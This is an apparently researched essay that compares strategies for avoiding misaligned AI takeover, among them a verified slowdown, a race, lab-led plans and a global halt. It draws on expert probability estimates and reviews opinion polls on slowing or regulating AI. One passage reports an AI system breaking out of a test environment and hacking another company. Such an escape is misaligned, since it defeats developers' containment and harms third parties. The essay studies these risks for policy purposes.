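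Extra research also has diminishing returns. Under a verified slowdown, Lifland expects safety work to use the equivalent of 100 billion H100 chips running for a year and a million years of researchers' labour, compared with 500,000 chips and 200 years of labour in a race. That is 200,000 times the compute and 5,000 times the labour, yet the chance of avoiding takeover doesn't quite triple. The authors concede that even a well-run Plan A carries significant existential risk.

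Avoiding misaligned takeover also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. AI Futures Project worries that if companies manage to control superintelligence, a tiny group of people, or even one person, could use it to take over the world. If a great future requires avoiding misaligned takeover, Lifland's figures imply that a slowdown that avoids takeover leads to a great future 58% of the time, compared with 40% for a race that avoids it.

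The table has no row for a global halt, which *AI 2040* calls Plan S, and includes its odds under "other". Lifland nevertheless lists it first among the plans that might compete with Plan A. *AI 2040* agrees that a halt is simpler than a slowdown and so harder for well-meaning officials to botch, but it prefers the slowdown because it expects any deal to break down eventually. Lifland estimates a roughly 35 to 40% chance that an international pause or slowdown collapses or becomes badly impaired within five years. If a halt collapses, the race restarts with less safety research done than after a slowdown, when researchers will have spent the time studying increasingly capable systems and getting useful work out of them.

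This preference depends on whether those more capable systems would be safe enough to work with and useful for the hard parts of alignment. Someone who thinks they would fall short on either count could accept Lifland's estimate of how long deals last and still prefer the halt.

### Disagreements among the authors

The authors largely agree on how likely their recommended plan, a verified slowdown, is to avoid takeover, with individual estimates from 70% to 81%. Their estimates for a race vary more, from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt).

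They disagree just as much about the lab-led plan. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of misaligned takeover at about 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead, the sixth author, at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. (Lifland's estimate is lower than the 60% in the table, perhaps because it refers to the particular lab-led plan in the scenario.) All six apparently think several years of careful work would solve most of the problem, but they disagree about how much a company could do in a few months. That is partly a technical question about how well present safety methods will work on stronger systems.

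Greenblatt's original 7% risk for Plan A also looks optimistic compared with the 19 to 30% that *AI 2040* gives for its own version. He may have changed his mind, but the two figures measure different things. Greenblatt's Plan A assumes that strong international cooperation already exists, while Lifland's estimate covers any attempt at a verified slowdown, including clumsy ones. If this difference explains most of the gap, then the gap roughly measures how much safety depends on governments having the will to carry out a plan after adopting it.

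All five experts who gave odds for each plan think a race is the most likely to happen. Larsen gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean 30% each, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%.

### Raising will or preparing for its absence

The overall chance of avoiding takeover is a weighted average across the plans:

P(avoiding takeover) = sum over all plans of P(plan) × P(avoiding takeover | plan)

An advocate can raise this total by making a verified slowdown more likely or by making the race safer. If a campaign moves one percentage point of probability from the race to a verified slowdown, the total rises by 0.72 − 0.25 = 0.47 points on Lifland's figures. If safety researchers raise the chance of avoiding takeover in a race from 25% to 26%, that helps only if the race happens, so the total rises by 0.25 to 0.50 points, depending on whose odds for the race one uses.

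Neither kind of work is clearly better, but combining each author's safety estimates with that author's own odds changes the result. For Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, the table below uses their full range of 70 to 81% for the slowdown.

| Author | Odds of a race | Chance of avoiding takeover in a race | Gain from moving one point from race to slowdown | Gain from making the race one point safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
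| Kokotajlo | 30% | 10% | 0.60–0.71 | 0.30 |
| Lifland | 25% | 25% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Greenblatt | 28% | 55% | 0.15–0.26 | 0.28 |

Greenblatt's numbers support his advice to prepare for low will, while Kokotajlo's favor, by at least two to one, trying to raise it. They agree almost exactly on how likely a race is, and the whole difference comes from how survivable they think it would be. Greenblatt's estimates for the lab-led plan also support preparing for low will. If that plan carries only a 20% risk of takeover, it is about as safe as a verified slowdown, and persuading one company to spend its lead would reduce takeover risk nearly as much as a treaty would. These figures come from different parts of *AI 2040* and may not describe exactly comparable versions of the plans, but only a large mismatch would reverse the pattern.

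These calculations leave out how much effort each strategy takes. On Lifland's figures, working on political will is the better choice if raising its probability by a percentage point takes less than about 1.9 times as much effort as making the race a point safer. Nobody has measured how much effort either takes. A treaty needs the consent of far more people than a safety team does, which favours Greenblatt's position. But finding safety methods that work in a hurry could prove nearly impossible, and then no amount of effort would make the race a point safer.

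Another advantage of safety research is that the same method often helps under several plans. The lowest odds that any author gives for each of Plans B, C+, C and D add up to 51%. If a new method makes each of those plans one percentage point safer, it adds at least 0.51 points to overall safety, slightly more than Lifland's 0.47.

The 0.47 may also be too high, because it is calculated as if a campaign would produce a typical verified slowdown. A deal that barely gets enough support would probably be weaker. In *total research transparency would be nice*, for example, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR calls the plan's openness "a very tall order" and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, something like "Plan A- or B+". If a slowdown of that kind had a 50% chance of avoiding takeover, moving a point from the race to it would add only 0.25.

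A campaign for a treaty can also lead to a different outcome. If it ends in domestic regulation, each point it moves away from the race is still worth 0.20. But a campaign that frightens officials about superintelligence might persuade them to attack China's AI projects instead of negotiating. *AI 2040* argues that leaders could easily turn Plan B into sabotage without any slowdown, and expects that to combine the dangers of the race with an earlier risk of war.

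### Whether preparing for a race makes one more likely

The arithmetic so far treats the two kinds of work as independent. Several writers debated whether they are in the autumn of 2026. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) groups the plans into "Plan A", which is any global pause, and "Plan C", which is whatever careful companies can do without one. He wants people to work as hard as they can for a pause while keeping Plan C ready. He argues against SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the view that companies that take the danger seriously should stop developing frontier AI, and their employees should quit, whatever competitors do. Alexander says this would sacrifice the backup plan for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause, or none.

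If a careful company stops and its competitors race on, some probability moves from the lab-led plan to the race. On Lifland's numbers, each point moved this way loses 0.15 points, while each point moved from the race to a verified slowdown gains 0.47. Stopping is therefore better on balance if it raises the chance of a slowdown by at least a third as much as it lowers the chance of a lab-led plan. On Greenblatt's figures, the increase would have to be about as large as the decrease, and possibly larger. Alexander's conclusion could be right on either set of numbers, but on Lifland's it requires the effect on governments to be quite small.

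In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the backup plan is hard to tell apart from acceleration, because the careful companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they can to have time to make it safe before anyone else catches up. He says this plan and the openly nationalistic case for racing "amount to basically the exact same thing" in practice. If Buterin is right, preparing for low political will could make a race more likely, and moving a single point of probability from a slowdown to the race would cancel the benefit of making the race one to two points safer.

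This objection applies to some kinds of low-will work more than others. A company that speeds up to gain a lead clearly adds to the race. A small team looking for ways to catch a deceptive model probably adds much less, although its results might make executives more comfortable about continuing. Greenblatt's Plan D mostly involves work like the small team's, while Plan C requires somebody to have a lead.

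Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues from both ethics and consequences. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that employees who quit and raise the alarm do have an effect. An expected-value calculation leaves out the ethical argument because it counts taking part in a race only as a way to change the odds. Mowshowitz adds that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it seems, because both support a global pause.

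Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause that would give up less. A leading company would stop capabilities research and move those staff to alignment and products. If other companies didn't follow, it would start training again. The company would lose some of its lead but would keep its people and could still carry out a lab-led plan. As a result, much less probability would move to the race. Irving also doubts that it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause unilaterally. To keep the promise, its managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what competitors intend, which companies don't usually do.

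### Listing preconditions

Barnett and Scher compare strategies by describing four scenarios: an Off Switch followed by a halt, a US national project that races for control of AI, light-touch regulation of private companies, and a world in which the threat of sabotage keeps everyone's AI development slow. They set out what would have to go right in each scenario and which research questions bear on it, but they don't give each one an overall probability.

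*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* calls this the broadest published plan because it covers several possible futures instead of following one path in detail. In the essay's interpretation, the halt is the best strategy because it depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in more than one way.

Both features can greatly affect a strategy's chance of success. If a strategy needs three independent conditions and each has a 70% chance of holding, it has a 34% chance of success. With five such conditions, the chance falls to 17%. If a strategy has two independent routes to success at 34% each, the chance that at least one works is about 57%.

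But counting conditions is a fair way to compare strategies only if the conditions are about equally likely, and political will is less likely than the halt's other conditions. If the chance of enough political will is 5%, the halt has at most a 5% chance of success, however few other conditions it has. A campaigner can learn from the list that political will is the obstacle, but not whether to spend the next year building it or working on something else.

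Listing the conditions for success does show assumptions that are hidden in a single estimate. Lifland's 72% for a verified slowdown rests on several, including that inspectors find nearly all the chips, that regulators judge correctly which systems are safe, and that the deal lasts long enough. If all three had to hold and were independent, each would need a chance of about 90% to give 72% overall. Lifland also gives the deal a 35 to 40% risk of failing within five years. Both estimates can be right because a deal that fails in its fifth year has still allowed years of safety research, so avoiding takeover doesn't strictly require the deal to last its full term. A reader can't tell from the 72% alone how much Lifland relies on this.

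### Few estimators and little feedback

These estimates come from very few people. Greenblatt contributed to both sets, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The *AI 2040* estimates come from people who work together, share a worldview and were publicly recommending one of the plans they rated. Such a group can agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, so their agreement about Plan A is less informative than their disagreement about everything else. Including outsiders with different premises would presumably widen the range of estimates.

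Some plans have also received more attention than others. In *Plan A*, a list of suggested research, Larsen (2026) says that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth, which makes the rivals hard to judge. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Detailed work exposes flaws, so the less developed plans may look better than they are. But a detailed story of success can make a plan seem more likely to succeed than it is, especially to the people who wrote it. Larsen would like to see competing scenarios for the other plans.

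AI Futures Project has some record as a forecaster. According to Hamamoto, it reported in August 2026 that AI seemed to be progressing at about 70 to 90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario. That prediction was somewhat too fast, but close enough to take the group seriously on the speed of AI progress over the next year or two. Its record is much weaker evidence that it can predict whether China would honour a treaty or whether a superintelligent system would turn on its makers. The group consulted policymakers and national security experts and ran tabletop exercises, but nobody has a track record on those questions, and a forecaster who was wrong about AI takeover might not get to correct the mistake.

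Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that a verified slowdown is substantially better than Plans B to D. The comparison with the race is fairly robust. If he has overestimated the safety of a slowdown by 20 points, the corrected figure is still 27 points above his figure for the race, and the lowest figure any author gave for the slowdown is 15 points above the highest for the race. The same error would leave the slowdown almost level with sabotage, at 52% against 50%, so that comparison is not robust to it.

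The advice about where to put effort is even less robust, since replacing Lifland's estimates with Greenblatt's reverses it. The estimates are therefore more useful for ranking the strategies than for choosing which one to work on.

### If the premises are wrong

All these estimates assume that superintelligence is coming. AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, doubts that the leading company would be far ahead or slow down voluntarily, and thinks people would lose control if the race continued. Many people reject some or all of this. According to Hamamoto, the economic commentator James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that the economy could grow by 50% in a year, as it does in *AI 2040*. Other critics think governments should treat AI as a normal technology. *Contra Scott on SURA* describes a large camp that expects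 AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution or the internet but not, for now, to replace everything people do.

If these critics are right, support for a slowdown is weak because leaders have correctly judged it unnecessary, not because they lack courage or attention. The estimates can't settle whether the critics are right, because they assume the premises that the critics dispute.

Lifland's figures can be used to estimate how much the dispute over the premises matters. Assuming there is no risk of takeover if the premises are false, replacing a race with a verified slowdown reduces the chance of misaligned takeover by 47 percentage points times the probability that they are true. For someone who is 90% sure of the premises, the reduction is about 42 points. At 10%, it is still almost five points, which is a large reduction in the chance of a permanent catastrophe. At 1%, it is about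 half a point.

A sceptic could fairly reply that the downsides don't shrink in the same way. If governments slow AI down and the danger turns out to be imaginary, people get new medicines and cheaper goods later than they otherwise would, officials gain new powers over research, and China and the United States will have spent years threatening each other's data centres for no reason. Even someone who gives the premises a 10% chance of being true has to decide whether five percentage points are worth those downsides, which depends on both how likely a takeover is and how bad it would be.

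Recent events have weakened some forms of scepticism. Buterin notes that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024, and that by 2026 AI was proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo points to OpenAI's AI breaking out of a test environment and hacking another company, Hugging Face. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions. The proof is evidence that AI is not about to stop improving, and the break-in is evidence that developers cannot easily contain what they build. Neither shows that AI systems will want lasting power or be able to keep it.

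Pethokoukis's objection weakens the political case for a verified slowdown, although AI could still escape human control in an economy that grows at 3% a year. *AI 2040* predicts that governments and voters will accept the inspections and the lost lead partly because extraordinary growth will make up for both. Without that growth, the deal would require more political will than *AI 2040* suggests, and the 3 to 15% odds would be too high.

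Low support for a slowdown could also come from people who have never thought about superintelligence. They might change their minds after a single frightening news story, and perhaps change back a month later. By contrast, people who have considered the danger and think it is remote should change their minds if AI systems keep escaping from their tests.

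## Opinion polls on slowing, stopping and regulating AI

The experts' odds depend partly on what voters would tolerate, and pollsters have often asked Americans about this. Many of the polls date from September 2026, when AI agents' break-ins were in the news and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the leading companies to slow down together. Depending on the question, between a fifth and four-fifths of Americans favour something like a stop.

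### The pace of AI development

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most useful question on pace, because it made people choose between stopping and slowing down. Interviewers read out four options for what AI companies in the United States should do and asked which came closest to the respondent's view. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down, so more than three-quarters wanted one or the other. The remaining 23% picked one of the other two options or gave no answer. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), the sample was 1,202 adults, interviewed from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days before Quinnipiac's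 poll, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The question was only about American companies, so it measures support for domestic pacing most directly, and support for a global halt or a verified slowdown only indirectly.

Other pollsters ask whether AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. In the survey, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans.

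In other polls, between half and nearly three-quarters of respondents said AI was moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May that the share was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll. In a Fox News poll, 6 in 10 registered voters thought the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that half of voters in a September poll thought AI was moving too fast. None of these answers amounts to support for a policy, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want laboratories to slow down, or may just want more time for schools and employers to adapt.

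People who favour restraint also have different fears. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of the adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents doing harm on their own. Political will requires a shared understanding of the problem, and a voter who mainly fears terrorists and fraudsters may want strict controls on who can use AI but see little point in halting research.

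### Why support for a stop runs from 21% to 82%

The largest swings come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves such systems safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

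In a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, 48% thought AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, is the source of the widely quoted figure that 64% of Americans oppose building superhuman AI until it is shown to be safe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, published the survey.

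| Pollster or source | What respondents could support | Alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US companies stop until safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| Landymore (Politico poll) | Pause development now | Keep building because of the benefits | 48% |
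| AI Policy Institute | The same temporary ban | No regulation | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette | Superhuman AI never, or only once confirmed safe and controllable | Looser conditions, or none | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | Disagreeing | 82% |

Sampling error can't explain the 34-point gap between 30% and 64%, which has a margin of error of about √(3.5² + 2.2²), or four points. The year between the two surveys can't explain it either, since support was lower in the later one. The remaining explanation is a difference in the questions.

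Most of the variation comes from which alternative respondents are offered. Suppose that voters see the three policies as a scale running from no rules to standards to a ban, and that each prefers whichever option is closest to their favourite. The AI Policy Institute's pairings then imply that about 21% like the ban best and 8% like having no rules best. The other 71% like standards best or aren't sure. When standards aren't an option, 42 of those 71 percentage points go to the ban, 9 go to no rules and 20 stay undecided. So the majority for a ban consists mostly of people who like it second best.

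The institute found the same pattern with data centres. Support for a ban on building them locally was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when it was data centres with guardrails. If this carries over to real politics, companies that block moderate regulation may be creating support for a ban, and a campaign for a halt would lose much of its public support once a legislature passed credible standards.

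The format of a question also affects the answers. Many people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. The 82% in the table agreed with a single statement that mentioned no downsides or rival policies. The Future of Life Institute's respondents rated several approaches separately, so they could support more than one. Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause, and nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development. Of the respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

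Acquiescence probably explains only a small part of the range, though. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they supported mandatory safety testing before release, 71% did and 13% didn't. When it made them choose between required and voluntary government review, 65% chose required and 22% chose voluntary. Naming an alternative lowered support for regulation by six points, whereas changing the alternative lowered support for the ban by 42.

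"Until safe" clauses raise support by letting each respondent assume a different length for the stop. Someone who expects a few months of testing and someone who expects decades of research can both agree to it. Barnett and Scher's halt is just as open-ended, but a pollster who mentioned that it might last decades would probably find less support. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines 30% who would never allow superhuman AI with about 34% who would allow it once it is confirmed safe and controllable. The first group wants more than a halt, while the second might accept anything from a strict licensing system upwards.

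Respondents in that survey had also just read a description of superhuman AI, which listed abilities such as outmanoeuvring human organisations in a military campaign and mentioned that critics warn of extreme risks. They had then rated lists of benefits and dangers, including human extinction. A campaigner could reasonably argue that people need some explanation before they can judge a technology that doesn't exist yet. The result then shows what people think after a short briefing, which is more useful for predicting how a debate might go than for describing opinion today.

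Sponsors choose the wording, the order of the questions and often which results to publish. Both the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute want stricter rules. Their sponsorship seems to have made little difference to the results on safety standards, because Quinnipiac, a university with no stake in the outcome, found even higher support than the AI Policy Institute did. The AI Policy Institute also published the finding that far more people preferred standards to the ban, although that result suits an organisation that recommends standards.

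The way a pollster recruits people can also affect the results. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, which came from opt-in web panels, only 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those aged 65 and over. Fortune reports that AP-NORC, which recruits at random, found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The questions weren't identical, but opt-in panels are least reliable for young adults, so claims about which generation would support a slowdown need particular care.

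### Restraint with a price attached

Few Americans oppose AI safety standards that would slow development. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% called it very or somewhat important to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with only 9% opposed. The same people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, by 53% to 34%, so many of them may not mind a delay. They also chose safety over staying at the forefront of innovation by 81% to 14%, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). The toplines of *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, show a similar result, 76% to 12%, with little difference between the parties.

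Losing ground to China is a more serious drawback, and polls disagree on whether voters would accept it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research in April preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

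The Politico poll found less support. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

The three polls asked about different trade-offs. The Fox News poll mentioned staying ahead only as a reason to go fast, so voters could choose caution without being told that China would overtake anyone. The Change Research poll mentioned that possible loss, but weighed it against stricter rules, which companies might be able to follow without slowing much. The Politico poll asked directly about slowing down. Support seems to fall as the restraint becomes more drastic and the loss more explicit. Domestic pacing is the worst case on both counts because it is drastic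 and unilateral.

As with governments, a voter who refuses to slow down alone might gladly support a pause that bound China too.

The share of people who say that leading in AI is important also depends on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI and 34% thought it somewhat important, a total of 77%. In the Quinnipiac survey, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, as Claims Journal reports. A poll by the conservative think tank American Compass (2026) let people answer that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. A quarter chose that answer, and only about half called winning important. Age also made a difference in Pew's survey, where 56%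 of those aged 65 and over thought US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

Many people are also mistaken about what they would be giving up. Only 12% of the adults in Pew Research Center's survey thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought the two were level and 33% weren't sure. American companies are in fact some months ahead. When a pollster asks about "losing America's lead", many respondents don't think there is one. If a president told them during a fight over a slowdown that the United States was ahead, some might value the lead more because they would have something to lose. Others might worry less because the country would have time to wait. I know of no way to tell from these polls which effect would be larger.

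To measure properly how a drawback affects support for slowing down, a pollster would split one sample at random into three groups. The pollster would ask the first group a plain question about slowing down, tell the second before asking that China might overtake the United States, and tell the third that China had agreed to slow down too and to admit inspectors. Any difference between the groups would come from the wording. The comparisons above are between separate polls with different samples, dates and questions, so they only suggest the direction of the effect. They also leave out the drawbacks that matter most in the plans, such as a stock market crash or new medicines arriving years late.

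### Which strategies pollsters have asked about

Americans have given the clearest answers on domestic regulation. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, with support from 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. The standards would have to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control, so voters were supporting more than labels and privacy notices. But the questions left out what makes standards hard to write, including who would do the testing and what would happen to a popular product that failed.

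People are less sure about who should enforce such rules. In the Fox News poll, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Bryson Gillette reports that the Future of Life Institute's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth. This ranking is mildly encouraging for a verified slowdown, which would need an international body.

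A lab-led plan doesn't need the public's consent, but the public's distrust of AI companies limits how far it can replace government regulation. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Few people would object if a company used its lead over competitors to work on safety, but the public would object if a government treated this as a reason not to legislate.

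The best evidence on denying compute to a rival is the American Compass survey, for which YouGov interviewed 1,000 registered voters in early May 2026. Respondents first heard arguments for and against selling AI chips to China and chose a side. They then heard about a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the best, and could switch to it. At the end, 58% still wanted to ban all sales, 33% would sell only older chips and 9% would sell the most advanced. American Compass campaigns for a complete ban, but its survey presented both sides, and the majority for a ban is firmer than most in this field because it held after respondents were offered a compromise. Only 39% of Generation Z wanted the full ban, although that figure comes from just 122 people.

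Blocking data centres, another form of compute governance, has become popular largely for reasons unrelated to governing AI. Seventy-two per cent of Americans would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to Claims Journal, which connects the backlash to rising electricity prices. Blocking enough data centres would slow AI down, but people who object to their power bills may be happy to see the same data centre built two states away, and their opposition doesn't show whether they want governments to track the chips inside it.

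Pollsters have given international agreements much less attention. Among voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, 55% supported coordinating AI standards with allies and 26% were opposed. Almost everything else on its list had stronger support, and the question did not cover China. In the American Compass poll, Americans wanted President Trump to seek a deal for more economic cooperation with China rather than take a hard line, by 66% to 12%. Even those classed as strong hawks preferred a deal, by 55% to 24%. Yet 70% of the same sample thought that anything that helps China's private companies could also help its military, because the Communist Party controls both. Politicians could use these results to argue either for or against an AI treaty.

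Pollsters have hardly asked about the measures that would take the most political will. These include letting Chinese auditors into a data centre in Virginia, accepting chips that report their location to a foreign government, and sabotaging a Chinese AI project when Beijing might retaliate. Most Americans have probably never considered these measures, so their first answers would depend heavily on the wording and could change as soon as party leaders took sides. Even so, a government would learn more from a few well-designed questions about reciprocal inspection than from another survey on whether AI is moving too fast.

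### How much people care

AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune. Roughly half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Competing with China therefore ranks last or close to it when people rate it alongside other goals, though opinion can split evenly when a pollster presents falling behind China as a consequence of slowing down.

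These ratings compare goals within AI policy, not AI with the cost of living, immigration or health care, and respondents can call every goal important without giving anything up. They therefore don't measure salience, and the polls contain only indirect signs of it. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this doesn't show that they would base their votes on it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, only about half of adults had often thought about AI's long-term effects.

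The intensity of people's answers suggests that their concern is serious. Seventy-four per cent of adults in the Quinnipiac University Poll called guardrails *very* important, and 38% were *very* concerned about human survival. Fox News found that voters worried more about AI's overall influence than about their own jobs. Some people worry more about their jobs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He said of AI in general, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

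Many people share that resignation. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% of respondents opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, but two-thirds expected someone to build it and only 23% expected anything to prevent it. People who think an outcome is inevitable have little reason to donate or campaign to stop it, however much they dislike it.

Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to reward. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks either party could gain by convincing people that it has the right approach, because concern is bipartisan and the public is waiting to see what politicians will do.

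Data centres are the AI issue that has come closest to deciding votes. Many candidates from both parties ran against AI expansion in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Claims Journal, and they were responding to local building projects and fears for jobs as well as the risk of catastrophe. Their supporters are an unreliable base for a verified slowdown, because a plan that compensated workers and moved the data centres elsewhere could satisfy many of them without slowing AI development.

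### Polls outside the United States

A global strategy needs support outside the United States, but there is less evidence about opinion in other countries, and most of it is less specific. British opinion looks much like American opinion, with safety standards more popular than bans. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Eighty-seven per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% would outlaw developing smarter-than-human AI. The same caution about sponsors applies to this poll as to the American ones.

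Pew asked a more general question in 25 countries in the spring of 2025. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The median across all the countries was 34%, and in South Korea it was 16%. Americans were among the most worried of those surveyed, so their answers are a poor guide to what voters elsewhere would accept. Pew also asked about mood rather than policy, so its results don't show whether Italians, for example, would support a halt.

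People in China appear to be much more positive about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But Ipsos interviews people in China online, and its sample is more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole. The question is also about consumer products, and someone who enjoys a translation app may still want the government to prohibit superintelligence.

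Fear of the authorities also leads some people to hide their opinions in polls. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) measured this with list experiments. Researchers give one random group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single item. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party, but estimated support in the list experiments was between 50% and 70%.

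Chinese respondents may answer more freely about AI policy than about the Party, because AI policy is less dangerous to discuss. But the government has made AI a national priority, so a respondent who wants to stop its development is disagreeing with official policy. A poll showing Chinese enthusiasm for AI could reflect an unknown mix of real optimism, official messaging and caution about criticizing the government. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so their statements and spending are better evidence than polls of whether Beijing would sign an agreement.

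### What majority opinion permits

A majority *permits* a strategy if a government could adopt it without most voters objecting, and *demands* it if politicians would lose support for failing to adopt it. The polls measure permission much better than demand.

| Strategy | Does American majority opinion permit it? |
|---|---|
| Global halt | Only if the alternative is no rules at all. An international halt is almost unpolled |
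| Verified slowdown | Probably, as far as slowing down goes. Inspections and a treaty with China are almost unpolled |
| Domestic pacing | Yes, until people expect China to pull ahead, when they split |
| Domestic regulation | Yes, by wide margins in both parties |
| Export controls | Yes, including a full ban on AI chip sales to China |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Unknown |
| Lab-led plan | Yes, but not as a substitute for law |
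| Unrestrained race | No, if it means leaving companies unregulated |

The entry for a verified slowdown is the least certain. It depends on the assumption that people who want American companies to slow down would support a slowdown at least as much if Chinese companies had to slow down too. That seems likely, because including China removes the main objection to slowing down alone, but people could object just as strongly to foreign inspectors.

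Politicians may not act on a policy that most voters support, because a small group that cares a great deal can outweigh a large one that cares a little. Suppose that 80% of voters favour a safety law and 2% of them would change their vote over it, while 10% oppose the law and 20% of them would change theirs. The supporters who would switch make up 1.6% of the electorate and the opponents who would switch make up 2%, so a politician who only counts votes would oppose a law with eight-to-one support. Pollsters could estimate the real percentages by asking people whether they would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked over AI. Donations and lobbying would probably give AI companies a further advantage. Estimating how often policies with this much support become law requires studying legislatures as well as polls.

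## From public opinion to legislation

In American states, policy matches majority opinion only about half the time. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) found this by comparing opinion with law on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. National surveys include too few people from small states to measure opinion there directly, so the study estimated each state's opinion statistically.

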